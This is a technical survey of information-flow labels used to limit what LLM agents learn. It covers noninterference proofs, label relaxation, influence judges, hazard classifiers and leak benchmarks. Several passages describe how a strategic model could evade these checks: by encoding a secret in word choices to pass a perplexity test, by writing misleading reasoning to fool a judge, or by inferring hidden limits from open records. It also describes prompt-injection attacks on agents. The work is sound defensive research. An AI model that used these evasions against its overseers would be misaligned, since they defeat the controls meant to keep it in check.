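A designer can test which kind a guarantee is by replacing each model output in the argument for it with the worst possible text. If the conclusion still follows, the guarantee holds for every model. If some step needs the model to behave, report on itself correctly or judge something honestly, the guarantee covers only models that do so. A clearance passes this test because ordinary code, rather than the model, compares the labels.

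A guarantee that needs a cooperative model can be good enough against prompt injection, where outsiders do not control the weights and a firm can test a model before relying on it. When the goal is to limit what the model learns, the model itself is the adversary, so requiring its cooperation means assuming there is no adversary.

A claim that something holds for every model needs a proof, because testing cannot establish it. Zhou and colleagues came fairly close by letting hostile text completely replace an agent's instructions, but they tested only four models on one set of attacks.

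### Conversations with labels

Garby and colleagues provide such a proof for LLMbda, their programming language for agents. They wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. They also used Lean to write the interpreter that runs LLMbda programs and calls the model, so the theorems apply to the software a firm would actually run.

An LLMbda program keeps a conversation with a model, which is a list of messages with a single label. These operations act on it:

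| Operation | What it does | What happens to the labels |
|---|---|---|
| send x | Adds x to the conversation | The conversation's label becomes its join with every label inside x |
| receive | Draws a reply from the model, adds it, and runs it as code | Everything the code computes carries at least the conversation's label |
| fork e | Runs e on a copy of the conversation, then restores the original | The result of e keeps its label, and so does the original conversation |
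| clear | Empties the conversation | The label drops to that of the tests the program is currently inside |
| assert a x | Stops the program unless the label of x may flow to a | None change |

The two-model pattern needs no special machinery in this language. Suppose a program wants a reader to check a page of the approvals manual. In simplified notation, where "ask" means send and then receive:

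```
answer = fork(clear; ask("Does this order need a second signature? " + page))
```

The page is restricted, so when the program sends it to the copied conversation, that conversation and the answer become restricted too. The planner's own conversation is unchanged when the fork ends. The program can pass the answer to a tool, but if it sends the answer to the planner, the planner's conversation also becomes restricted.

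### The noninterference theorem

The theory represents the model as a function w(r | c), the probability that it gives reply r to conversation c. For each conversation, these probabilities are at least zero and add up to at most 1. The proof assumes nothing else about how the model chooses its replies. The theorem therefore covers even a model that always writes the script most likely to expose the signing limit. The proof also assumes nothing about how the interpreter turns replies into code, so text designed to confuse that step can't break the guarantee.

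Now take an observer who may see data labeled up to m. Two conversations or programs are indistinguishable to this observer, written ~ₘ, if they differ only in data that the observer may not see. Let ⟦C, e⟧ₘ be the probabilities of the possible final results, as they appear to the observer, when program e starts with conversation C. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, because a program may never produce a result. The theorem holds for every m:

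if C₀ ~ₘ C₁ and e₀ ~ₘ e₁, then ⟦C₀, e₀⟧ₘ ⌣ ⟦C₁, e₁⟧ₘ

The symbol ⌣ means "compatible". Two sets of probabilities are compatible if some third set is at least as large for every result and still adds up to at most 1. For example, suppose two firms have signing limits of 5,000 and 10,000 and run the same program:

| | "Submit" | "Wait" | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 5,000 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
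| Limit of 10,000 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Larger of the two | 0.5 | 0.5 | |

The larger values add up to 1, so these probabilities are compatible, and the firms might differ only in which runs fail to finish. If every run finished, the theorem would rule out probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 in one firm and 0.4 and 0.6 in the other, because the larger values would add up to 1.2. When every run finishes, compatible probabilities must be equal. Otherwise, the statistical distance between them (half the sum of the differences) is at most the average chance of getting no result. In the table, the distance and the average chance are both 0.15.

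To prove this, Garby and colleagues define an imaginary way of running programs that skips a computation as soon as its label becomes too high for the observer, and puts an empty value in its place. They then show three things:

1. The imaginary run gives every result at least as much probability as the real run does.
2. It gives the same probabilities for any two starting points that the observer cannot distinguish, because it skips whatever differs between them.
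3. Its probabilities add up to at most 1.

The imaginary run therefore supplies the third set of probabilities that compatibility requires.

### Relaxing trust without relaxing secrecy

An agent that may never act on untrusted data is not very useful, so LLMbda includes an *endorse* operation that marks data as trusted. Endorsing a value changes its trust level from i to j but keeps its secrecy level s, so its label changes from (i, s) to (j, s).

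The second theorem covers programs that use this operation. Noninterference still holds for any observer whose label has the least trusted level on the trust axis, which means the observer may see data no matter how unreliable it is. Secret data cannot affect what this observer sees, even if an attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs, and no matter which of them the program endorses.

This is useful to the engineering firm. To buy a gasket, the assistant's planner could write a script that endorses a price from a supplier's page. If the planner were hostile, it could endorse everything and the trust labels would protect nothing, but the approvals manual would still be restricted.

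The theorem also holds with trust and secrecy swapped. Programs could then lower secrecy labels without weakening the guarantee for trust. A firm would need this to show its planner typed answers about the manual. The second theorem would no longer protect secrecy, so the firm would have to limit those answers with a ledger.

### Making the planner the observer

Garby and colleagues mostly have in mind an observer outside the agent. To limit what a planner learns, a designer can treat the planner's conversation as the observer and proceed as follows:

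1. Set the clearance c to (untrusted, open), and start the planner's conversation with that label.
2. Before sending the planner a message, join all the labels inside it and assert that the result may flow to c.
3. To let the task continue when a message fails, use LLMbda's label test, which returns true or false instead of stopping the program, and send a fixed notice such as "not available".

Starting the conversation as untrusted also marks everything the planner writes as untrusted, which is right if the planner may be the adversary. Step 2 has to include labels nested inside a record, because sending the record adds all of those labels to the conversation's label.

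Every message passes the check, so the conversation's label never rises above c, and an observer at c can see the whole conversation. The trust part of c is the least trusted level, so the second theorem applies. Now compare two firms that differ only in their restricted data. If every run finishes, any given conversation with the planner is exactly as likely in one firm as in the other, so the planner can't learn from it what the manual contains. (If the program clears the conversation partway through, the designer can apply the theorem separately to the part before that.)

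The earlier comparison of two firms gave the same result for a planner that received only variable names. The theorem also covers a planner that can read open data, write scripts with branches and send restricted pages to readers in forked conversations.

### What the theorem leaves out

Whether a program finishes may still depend on the signing limit, so the firm has to keep reports of failed runs from the planner.

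The theory also assumes that each reply depends only on the conversation the model receives. A run with replies r₁, r₂ and so on has this probability, where cᵢ is the conversation at call i:

w(r₁ | c₁) × w(r₂ | c₂) × …

This assumption fails if the provider carries memory from one call to another. Suppose a reader is given the signing limit in a forked conversation, and the provider saves a note about it and adds the note to later calls. The planner could then receive the limit even though LLMbda has discarded the fork. The firm would have to turn such features off or run the model on its own machines.

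Training on transcripts causes a similar problem over a longer period. If the provider trains its next model on the reader's conversations, the function w will depend on the manual's contents. The theorem doesn't cover this, because it compares two runs of the same model. It also doesn't cover anything already in the weights. A model that learned the limit in training can output it in both firms, and the theorem would still hold, because the manual added nothing.

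Garby and colleagues also note that their theory treats all data sources as part of the program, so it doesn't describe everything a real tool might do outside the program. The developers have to label the sources correctly as well.

### Two successes in 1,296 attacks

Garby and colleagues tested their Randori agent, whose planner practices on invented data, on the banking tasks in AgentDojo. They ran each combination of 16 tasks and nine attacks three times, for 432 attacked runs per model. The table compares Randori with CaMeL, for which some runs did not complete.

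| Agent | Model | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 2 of 432 |
| | Qwen3.7-plus | 63.4% | 0 of 432 |
| | MiMo-v2.5 | 59.5% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori without *endorse* | Qwen3.7-plus | 60.2% | 0 of 432 |
| | MiMo-v2.5 | 56.2% | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL without policy checks | GPT-5.2 | 71.1% | 1 of 240 |
| | MiMo-v2.5 | 72.2% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL with policy checks | GPT-5.2 | 30.0% | 0 of 231 |
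| | MiMo-v2.5 | 41.5% | 0 of 357 |

Randori completed far more tasks than CaMeL with its checks on. Garby and colleagues also describe Randori as matching CaMeL with its checks off, within the margin of error. That is fair for the runs without attacks, but under attack with MiMo-v2.5, Randori was almost 13 points behind CaMeL with its checks off.

In both successful attacks, the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, and the attacker replaces the file with a different payment request. Randori may endorse the file's contents because the task requires it, and the money then goes to the attacker. Without *endorse*, the label checks block both the attacker's payment and the legitimate one.

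Randori's guarantee for trust therefore holds for every model only if the planner can't use *endorse*. Without *endorse*, even the plan of "a fully compromised model", as Garby and colleagues put it, has to obey the policies built into the tools. If the planner can use *endorse*, the guarantee depends on its judgment about what to trust. The guarantee for secrecy holds either way, but these runs don't test it directly because the benchmark counts harmful actions.

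### Keeping only the labels that mattered

LLMbda gives each reply the combined labels of everything in the conversation, as the basic FIDES loop does. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label propagation through language models an open problem and accepts combining all the labels as the only safe assumption for now. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for agents, also combines the labels of all inputs that may have influenced an output. The disadvantage is label creep, the buildup of strict labels that stopped the basic FIDES loop from finishing many tasks.

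An obvious remedy is to work out which inputs mattered and drop the labels of the others. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, do this in four steps:

1. The model answers a question from all the documents.
2. For each less strict label, the program keeps only the documents at or below that label and measures how well the model predicts the same answer from them.
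3. If the prediction is almost as good, the program accepts the less strict label.
4. The model answers again from the remaining documents alone, and the program returns only the new answer.

Step 2 measures perplexity, which is 1 if the model predicts every word with certainty and rises as the text becomes harder to predict. The program accepts a label if the perplexity of the answer increases by no more than a fixed tolerance λ. Suppose a user asks for the population of New York City, and a trusted page and an untrusted page both give it. The trusted page is enough to predict the answer, so the program can drop the untrusted page and return a trusted answer.

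Siddiqui and colleagues compared this method with introspection, which means asking the model which documents it used. They tested both on two sizes of Llama 2, a very old model family.

| Test | Method | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding exactly the right labels for questions about personal records | Four-step method | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| | Introspection | 1.6% | 12.7% |
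| Relaxing the label in agent conversations where this was possible | Four-step method | 85% | 95% |
| | Introspection | 45% | 80% |

The agent test had only 20 conversations in which a less strict label was possible. On a larger set of questions about news articles, the four-step method relaxed 57% of the labels that could be relaxed when it used the smaller model and 39% when it used the larger one. It also sometimes chose a label that was too permissive, which can make the new answer worse. The answer's label is still correct, because the model wrote the answer without the excluded documents. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that this holds even if a document contains a prompt injection, since the program enforces it.

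The text of the new answer therefore passes the test, but the choice of label does not. In step 1 the model reads everything, including restricted documents. If the signing limit is above 5,000, a strategic model could write a first answer that only the manual would make likely, and the label would stay restricted. Otherwise, it could write an answer that the open documents make likely, and the label would become open. Anyone who sees the label then learns one bit about the limit.

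The engineering firm doesn't need the search anyway. Siddiqui and colleagues note that if a designer knows the required label in advance, the program can retrieve only documents at or below it. The label then acts as a clearance, and no instance of the model has to read the manual.

### What happens without the second answer

Rerunning the model takes time and money, so a developer might be tempted to skip step 4 and give the first answer the less strict label. The guarantee would then depend on the measurement of influence, which a strategic model could get around.

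Suppose a reader has seen the signing limit and encodes it in a 50-token answer by choosing among phrases that would all be equally natural without the manual. In the simplest case, the reader is certain of every token when it has the manual, so the perplexity is 1. Without the manual, an answer that encodes b bits has a perplexity of 2^(b/50). In their agent test, Siddiqui and colleagues set the tolerance λ to 0.2, which allows a perplexity of up to 1.2:

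b ≤ 50 × log₂ 1.2 ≈ 13

Thirteen bits are enough to encode a limit of 5,000. The program would find that the manual had almost no influence on the answer and label the answer open, even though it contained the encoded limit. Step 4 prevents this because the model writes the second answer without the manual and so has nothing to encode.

Introspection is easier to defeat, since a model that used the manual can deny using it. Even a cooperative model may answer honestly and still be wrong, as the results for the smaller Llama model suggest.

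*GIF* (2026) measures how much part of the input influences a model's output by slightly changing that part's numerical representation and measuring how much the output probabilities change. This is harder to fake than the model's own report, but the guarantee covers only small changes. If the answer depends on whether a limit in the input is above 5,000, slightly changing a limit of 7,000 may have no effect, even though the answer reveals which side of 5,000 the limit is on.

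### Asking whether it would have happened anyway

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which examines an agent's logs after a run to find which outside sources influenced its actions. It first builds a graph of where each piece of data went, including data the agent saved in memory and retrieved in a later session. For each sensitive action the agent took, NeuroTaint then checks whether the action contains text from an outside source, either word for word or reworded.

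If no such text appears, NeuroTaint uses a judging model to predict what the agent would have done without a given input. For example, an e-mail that claims to set out company policy may lead an agent to forward customers' messages to an outsider, although the forwarded messages contain none of the e-mail's text. The judging model receives the original history and a copy in which a neutral placeholder replaces the e-mail, then predicts whether the agent would still have forwarded the messages and reports its confidence. If it predicts that the agent would not have forwarded them, NeuroTaint reports that the e-mail influenced the action.

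Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios, half of which contain an influence to detect.

| | NeuroTaint | FIDES, as tested |
|---|---|---|
| Influences detected, out of 200 | 187 | 108 |
| False alarms, out of 200 | 16 | 106 |
| Detected among the 40 that mainly needed the judge | 37 | 17 |

The comparison is probably unfair to FIDES. Cai and colleagues tested a baseline that looks for known paths between tools, whereas FIDES, by Costa and colleagues, labels each output with the join of the labels on the whole context. FIDES would mark the forwarding of customers' messages as untrusted without working out why the agent did it. It would also mark many harmless actions as untrusted, which is the problem NeuroTaint is meant to help with.

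The case for using NeuroTaint against prompt injection is reasonable. Cai and colleagues assume an attacker who can publish web pages or send e-mails but can't change the model or its instructions. The outcome doesn't affect the judge, and a person can review what NeuroTaint flags. The audit adds only a quarter of a second per run on average. Even in this setting, though, the judge could be fooled too, because it reads the attacker's text in the original history.

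If the agent is the adversary, an honest judge may not be enough. Suppose an assistant has learned from the manual that the signing limit is 5,000 and submits an order for 4,990. NeuroTaint's logs include the assistant's written reasoning, so the assistant could write that a supplier's discount brought the price down to 4,990. The judge would then have good reason to think the order would have been the same without the manual. If the judge is another instance of the assistant's model, it may also have its own reasons to give that answer.

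If a program removes a label whenever a model reports that there was no influence, one model that uses the manual and always reports that it didn't is enough to break the guarantee. If a different model is the judge, the guarantee requires that the judge is honest and that the agent can't fool it.

Even a perfect judge of influence would not be enough for a designer who wants to limit what an assistant knows, because an assistant can know something without acting on it. Suppose an assistant read the signing limit this morning but has not used it yet. The judge would correctly find that the limit did not influence today's orders, even though the assistant knows it.

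A firm can safely let a model act as a judge that makes labels stricter, as long as the judge can't relax them. The program would start with the join of all the labels and let the judge add restrictions. If the judge lied or missed something, the label would be no weaker than it would be without one. The firm could also run NeuroTaint on its logs every night and investigate whatever it flags, provided nobody treats a night without alarms as evidence that the assistant hasn't learned the limit.

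## Labels by source and labels by hazardous content

The clearance, the noninterference theorem and a judge that can only make labels stricter all assume that a restricted fact arrives with the label "restricted". Whether it does depends on how the firm assigns the first label. A provenance label is based on where content came from, while a hazard label is based on what a model could do if it knew the content. Agent defenses mostly use provenance labels, but the designers of the engineering assistant care about hazard.

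### Labels that ignore the text

The program can label a result according to the tool that produced it, before anyone reads the result. Costa and colleagues did this in AgentDojo by wrapping the tools in small functions that attach labels as each tool reads its data. Some of these wrappers work for many tools. The method takes little work and is hard to fool, because neither the text of an e-mail nor the arguments of a strategic planner can change the fact that the text came from the mail tool.

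Source labels also suit prompt injection because whether to trust a text depends largely on who could have written it, and a program can often establish that. For example, mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, and outsiders can't alter some of the time stamps that a system generates. Costa and colleagues used a blunter rule in their tests, labeling a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark targeted it. To label hazardous content the same way, a firm would have to know in advance which fields contain barred facts.

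### Restricted facts on open pages

Suppose a supplier's website has a page of advice for sales agents. The page mentions that the engineering firm's orders go through faster if they are under 5,000, because Maria can then approve them alone. The program labels the page "open" because it came from the public web. But it labels the approvals manual's chapter on numbering purchase orders "restricted", although the assistant could do no harm with that chapter.

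| | Harmless to know | Hazardous to know |
|---|---|---|
| Open source | Gasket sizes in a catalog | Advice to sales agents about the signing limit |
| Restricted source | How the firm numbers purchase orders | The signing limit in the manual |

The firm has a reason to hide the limit from its assistant even if anyone can read it on the web. The designers want to restrict what the assistant knows, not what outsiders know, and the assistant can use the limit equally well wherever it read it. American rules on state secrets treat leaks similarly. Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), information does not automatically lose its classification when somebody discloses it without permission.

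Hazard also depends on who is asking and why. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark on the misuse of scientific knowledge, grades each question on one scale for the material and another for the apparent intent. A question about the most hazardous material gets a severity of 3 out of 5 if the apparent intent is only basic understanding, but it can get a 5 if the intent is to optimize a dual-use process in a way that leans toward attack.

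Judging intent from the wording of a request is risky because the user can invent a good reason. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) therefore proposes checking credentials, such as membership of a research institution. A classifier would sort the model's answers into categories such as advanced virology, and the system would release an answer only to users with the right credentials. For the engineering assistant, the clearance serves as the credential. The designers can set it in advance, based on the assistant's tools, and ignore any reasons the planner gives for wanting a page.

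### Lists, people and classifiers

The simplest way to assign a hazard label is to guess from the source. Somebody decides that anything from the manual or the finance department's mailbox is probably hazardous, and lists those sources.

People can also read the documents. Under the Obama administration's order, an official may classify information only if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and only if the official can identify or describe the damage. The result is a hazard label with three levels, depending on how serious the damage would be. Several details of the order would be useful to the firm:

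- Officials mark which portions of a document are classified. The sentence about the signing limit could then have a different label from the rest of the e-mail about the weld test.
- Classifications expire. The date of the auditors' visit is worth hiding until they have come and is mostly harmless afterwards.
- Anyone who summarizes classified documents must carry the markings over to the summary and use the longest period of classification among the sources. This is a join that people carry out by hand.

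Officials must leave information unclassified if there is significant doubt about whether it needs to be classified, partly because citizens should know what their government does. An assistant has no such claim to information, so the firm might want to reverse this rule. It could restrict doubtful passages and accept that the assistant would be less useful.

The main problem with human classification is the time it takes. At 30 seconds a passage, one person would need about 833 hours, or 21 working weeks, to label 100,000 passages.

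A classifier is a program, often a small language model, that estimates whether each passage is hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues first built a simpler filter, which flagged any document containing at least two of 6,178 terms that a language model had collected from papers related to biological threats. In tests, it caught 98% of the relevant documents. But only 58% of the documents it flagged were relevant in a test based mostly on scientific papers, and 44% when the test included web pages. The list included terms such as "taq dna polymerase", an enzyme that ordinary laboratories use routinely.

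More sophisticated classifiers have problems too. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared several for detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best, a large model with written instructions, had an F1 score of 0.96 on test documents written by language models. (F1 combines the share of hazardous documents that a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect classifier scores 1.) But when the researchers used it as a second check on real training data, the trained model's score on weapons questions rose slightly. They suspect that the real documents differed too much from the synthetic ones. A smaller classifier, used alone, lowered the score from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%.

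Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes deployed classifiers that monitor requests to Claude Fable 5 and send flagged ones to a less capable model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, because harmless and harmful biology are hard to separate. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the classifiers on more detailed rules, which reduced the number of redirected biology requests by about 85%. It checked that the new classifiers would still generally catch harmful and dual-use research requests but did not publish a miss rate, so it is hard to tell whether they miss more of these requests than the old ones did.

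### Five missed passages and 999 false alarms

Suppose the assistant's tools can return 100,000 passages, of which 1 in 1,000 is hazardous. The firm's classifier catches 95% of the hazardous passages (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Total | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | 999 | 98,901 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 blocked passages (8.7%) are hazardous. The classifier's F1 score would be about 0.97 on a test with equal numbers of hazardous and harmless passages, but 0.16 on the firm's actual mix.

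Some classifiers have far fewer false alarms. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first system for blocking weapons-related requests wrongly refused 0.38% of harmless requests, and a newer one refused 0.05% during a month of real use. The next table applies these rates to the same 100,000 passages, assuming 95% recall. The last row assumes that a keyword list with 98% recall flags 8.42% of all passages, the share that O'Brien and colleagues' list flagged in their main training set.

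| False alarms among harmless passages | Hazardous passages let through | Harmless passages blocked | Share of blocked passages that are hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 999 | 8.7% |
| 0.38% | 5 | 380 | 20% |
| 0.05% | 5 | 50 | 66% |
| 8.3% (keyword list) | 2 | 8,322 | 1.2% |

The firm probably couldn't match the 0.05% rate. Most requests to a general assistant have nothing to do with weapons, so a classifier can easily rule them out. Much of a manufacturing firm's e-mail mentions orders and payments, so it would be harder to tell apart from the barred material.

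False alarms are easier to fix than missed passages. A person could review all 1,094 blocked passages in about nine hours and release the harmless ones, but this review wouldn't find the five hazardous passages that the classifier missed.

Five passages in 100,000 may seem few, but the planner doesn't choose what to read at random. A curious assistant that searched its mail for "signature" might find all five at once. People also repeat facts. If 40 e-mails mention the signing limit and the classifier's errors are independent, the chance that it misses at least one is

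1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

A classifier that recognizes a phrase once will usually recognize it again, so the real chance may be lower, but the assistant needs only one of the 40.

Missing one item matters less when filtering training data than when filtering an assistant's context. O'Brien and colleagues' main training set had about 410 million documents, and a model would probably learn very little from one that the filter missed, but one missed e-mail in the assistant's context can give it the exact limit.

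### A probabilistic filter at the entrance

Hazard classifiers bring back the problem that led Costa and colleagues to use information-flow control. They objected that existing defenses against prompt injection were mostly probabilistic, so they might stop an attack but couldn't guarantee it. In their tests, the best earlier defense of this kind, which has a model remove tools the task doesn't need, let 20 attacks through, while none succeeded against the planners with label policies turned on.

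If a classifier assigns the labels, the firm's deterministic system depends on a probabilistic filter. The program will reliably keep out every passage labeled "restricted", but 5% of the hazardous passages won't have that label and will count as open under the noninterference theorem.

An attacker can keep rewriting an injected instruction until the injection filter misses it. A hazard classifier has an easier job with an engineer's text about a weld test, because the engineer isn't trying to get past it. This advantage disappears if another model instance wrote the text. A purchasing assistant could pass on the signing limit in notes phrased to look harmless, especially if the classifier was a much weaker model.

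### Harmless facts that reveal a hazardous one

Even perfect labels on individual passages would not be enough, because a collection can be more sensitive than any of its items, and a reader can work out hidden values from visible ones. In database security, these problems are called aggregation and inference, respectively. As an example of aggregation, one entry in a staff directory reveals little, but the whole directory shows how a firm is organized.

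For an example of inference, suppose the materials database records the total of each order and how long it took to go out:

| Order total | Working days before the order went out |
|---|---|
| 1,850 | 0 |
| 4,700 | 0 |
| 4,980 | 0 |
| 5,150 | 3 |
| 9,400 | 4 |

Orders above some limit between 4,980 and 5,150 are evidently handled differently. An assistant that knows how firms work would guess that they need a second signature and that the limit is 5,000. A clearance check wouldn't prevent this guess, because every record is open and so is the join of their labels. The ledger wouldn't prevent it either, because it counts answers drawn from restricted documents and the assistant has used none.

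The Obama administration's order allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items, although *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter on American secrecy rules, acknowledges that it might seem obvious such a compilation should stay unclassified. Under Section 1.7(e), the compilation must reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the order's standards for classification and that the individual items don't already reveal. An earlier order had the same wording. While it was in force, the US Navy told its classifiers to pay more attention to compilations, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

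The engineering firm could add a similar rule, but somebody would have to identify the dangerous combinations. A person could review the 1,225 pairs among 50 sources, but not all of the more than one quadrillion possible combinations. Restricting one of the items would usually be simpler. For example, if the firm hid the number of days each order took, the totals alone would not reveal the limit.

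A strategic planner could also look for combinations of facts that nobody had thought of. Wybitul describes a similar attack on systems that refuse harmful questions, in which a user splits one harmful question into several mundane ones. A classifier could check for revealing combinations by reading the planner's whole context along with each new result. But what a set of facts reveals depends on how well the reader can draw conclusions, so a small classifier may not notice that a stronger planner can deduce the limit from a table. Combinations that were harmless may also become harmful when the firm upgrades its assistant.

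### The suspicious payment

The banking task in which the planner, GPT-4o, changed a password because a payment looked suspiciously large is a real case of inference from visible data. The program had labeled the amounts and dates "trusted" and hidden the untrusted subject lines in variables. The planner relied on the amount alone, so its context stayed trusted and the program allowed the password change. If it had opened a subject line to check what the payment was for, its context would have become untrusted and the program would have blocked the change. The planner violated no label, and Costa and colleagues describe the change as permissible by design, although it was a poor decision.

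This outcome is acceptable for a defense against injection, because no text in the subject line could have influenced the planner. It is less reassuring for a designer who wants to limit what the planner knows, because a planner that can judge a payment from its amount can also judge from an order's total whether the order needs a second signature.

Noninterference doesn't rule this out. It keeps the hidden data from affecting the conversation once the open data is fixed, but it doesn't limit Pr(hidden data | open data), which is how confidently someone could guess the hidden data from the open data. Someone with the order records could guess the signing limit with high confidence. The theorem compares two firms with the same records and different signing limits, but in practice a firm with a different limit would have different records.

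### What the model already knows

The assistant guesses that the limit is 5,000 rather than 5,037 because of knowledge in its weights, which labels on new content can't control. If the page for sales agents was in the training data, the model may already have learned the limit. *Classification of Compilations of Information* recommends classifying only information that can be kept from an adversary, and by that standard there is little point in restricting a fact the model can recite.

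Removing such knowledge calls for training methods, such as the removable modules that Anthropic developed with AE Studio. Each module consists of extra neurons in every layer of the network. When the model trains on a virology text, the general part of the network can help predict the text, but only the virology module learns from it. In experiments on models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as leaving its subject out of training, and the method worked better as the models got larger. The experiments measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they performed real tasks.

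This method also depends on hazard labels, because somebody has to sort the training text by subject before the right module can learn from it. Glarou and Jaggi's suppression method needs hazard labels too. They point out that hazardous documents the classifier misses stay in ordinary training, and they did not test how much a worse classifier would matter. Their classifier also sorted some of the evaluation text, so the evaluation may have the same blind spots as the training.

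Anthropic warns that some dual-use knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. Knowledge about purchasing is probably like this. An assistant that did not know how firms approve payments would be less worrying, but it might also be unable to fill in a purchase order. The firm therefore has to accept that the assistant will be good at guessing its rules, and withhold the records that would confirm a guess.

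### Whether a list of sources is enough

For a subject as narrow as one firm's approval rules, there is a good case for using a list of sources instead of a classifier. The firm wrote the rules and knows where they are kept, so somebody could draw up the list in an afternoon, and an auditor could check it. A list would not work nearly as well for hazardous biology, which is scattered across papers and web pages that are mostly about other subjects.

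Labels by source can miss facts that people copy out of the listed sources. The program carries labels through its own computations, but if an engineer reads the manual and mentions the signing limit in an e-mail, the e-mail won't have the label. American officials who summarize classified documents must copy the markings into their summaries and take a course on this at least every two years. Engineers discussing a weld test are unlikely to be so careful. The list therefore becomes less accurate as facts spread, and the firm may not notice.

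The firm could start with the source list and let a classifier add restrictions, so that each result gets the join of the two labels:

label = source label ⊔ classifier label

On the public web, where the source label is "open", the classifier would reduce the share of hazardous pages that get through from 100% to about 5%. E-mail is already labeled "restricted", so none of it gets through. If the firm used the same classifier to release harmless messages, about 5% of the hazardous ones would be released too. It would be safer to leave the e-mail restricted and have engineers enter the assistant's test results in a form with fixed fields for the part, the load and the outcome.

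## Measuring what an agent has learned

A firm that has labeled its sources and restricted its e-mail would want to test whether its assistant can still find out the signing limit. AgentDojo, the benchmark used for most results on injection defenses, can't test this because its scores don't depend on what an agent reads.

### What AgentDojo scores

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated environments, each with its own data (an inbox, a calendar, bank transactions) and tools that read or change it. A user task is an ordinary request, such as paying the bill in a certain file. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account, and the benchmark hides the instruction in data that the agent is likely to read. Each user task runs with each injection task in the same environment:

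| Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The benchmark has grown since then. Costa and colleagues used a version with 36 injection tasks, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 pairs.

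AgentDojo reports three numbers: the share of user tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share of pairs of user task and attacker goal in which it completes the user's task despite the attack, and the share of those pairs in which the attacker's goal succeeds. Each task has a short function that checks the agent's reply and the environment before and after the run, then returns pass or fail. Debenedetti and colleagues preferred these functions to a language model judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

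### A perfect score after reading everything

Suppose the engineering firm adds its approvals manual, the finance director's mailbox and the auditors' calendar to the banking environment. A user asks for the December bill to be paid, and the bill contains an injected instruction. Two agents do the task:

1. The first opens the bill, ignores the injected instruction, pays the bill and reports that it has done so.
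2. The second opens every file, message and calendar entry, then does exactly what the first one did.

The scoring functions receive the same reply and the same two states of the environment in both cases, so they return the same results. If both agents did this on every task, both would score 100% for completion and 0% for attack success, although the second agent's planner would have read every barred document. Extra reading affects the scores only if it changes the agent's reply or the state of the environment.

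AgentDojo could support a third score. Each user task comes with a list of tool calls that solve it, so another function could compare the agent's log with that list and flag unnecessary reading. This would detect the second agent's extra reading, but not a signing limit that reached the planner through a tool description or an error message.

### Benchmarks in which the model keeps the secret

Other benchmarks measure leaks, but mostly leaks from the model to somebody else. In *Whispers in the Machine*, Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues (2024) hid a secret string in an agent's e-mail, notes, calendar or cloud storage and told the agent never to disclose it. They tested ten agents with 20 combinations of tools and 14 kinds of attack, and counted a leak whenever the string appeared in a message that the attacker could see. When the researchers simply asked for the secret, most agents revealed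 it 1–7% of the time. The attacks raised every agent's rate by a factor of 1.3 to 8.

They also tested two Llama models without tools by writing the secret into the models' instructions. Neither model revealed it in reply to 100 harmless questions, such as whether it liked pineapple on pizza. This is a good result if the aim is to keep the secret from an outsider, but every run failed if the aim is to keep it from the model, which received the secret before the first question.

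Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, distinguish the private items a system selects for the model from the items an attacker can recover from its output. They sent 30 attack queries to each of several systems, repeated this with five random seeds, and tested five models. In the two systems with a memory of past interactions, every attack recovered everything the system had selected. In a system that retrieves documents, between 80% and 98% of attacks recovered something, but at most 21% recovered everything.

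One result shows that a score based on what an outsider obtains can mislead a designer who wants to limit what the model learns. When MiniMax-M2.5 retrieved four documents per query instead of two, it read twice as much, but the share of complete leaks, in which the attacker got the full set, fell from 21.3% to 5.6%.

Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, study a personal assistant that holds someone's private records while an attacker tries to get them. In one attack, the attacker lists true and false claims about the victim and asks the assistant to delete the false ones. The assistant writes nothing private, but the claims it leaves are the true ones. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) uses a similar setup in 120 sessions to check whether an agent puts private values into tool calls after being told not to use them.

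| Benchmark | Who has the secret | Who is the observer | What counts as a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Usually the agent, if there is one | Usually an outside attacker | The attacker's goal succeeds |
| Evertz and colleagues | The agent, through its tools or instructions | An outside attacker | The secret string appears in a message |
| Huang and colleagues | The agent's memory, documents or tools | An outside attacker | The output reveals a private item |
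| Shim and colleagues | The agent | Someone who deals with the agent | The agent's words or actions reveal a private item |
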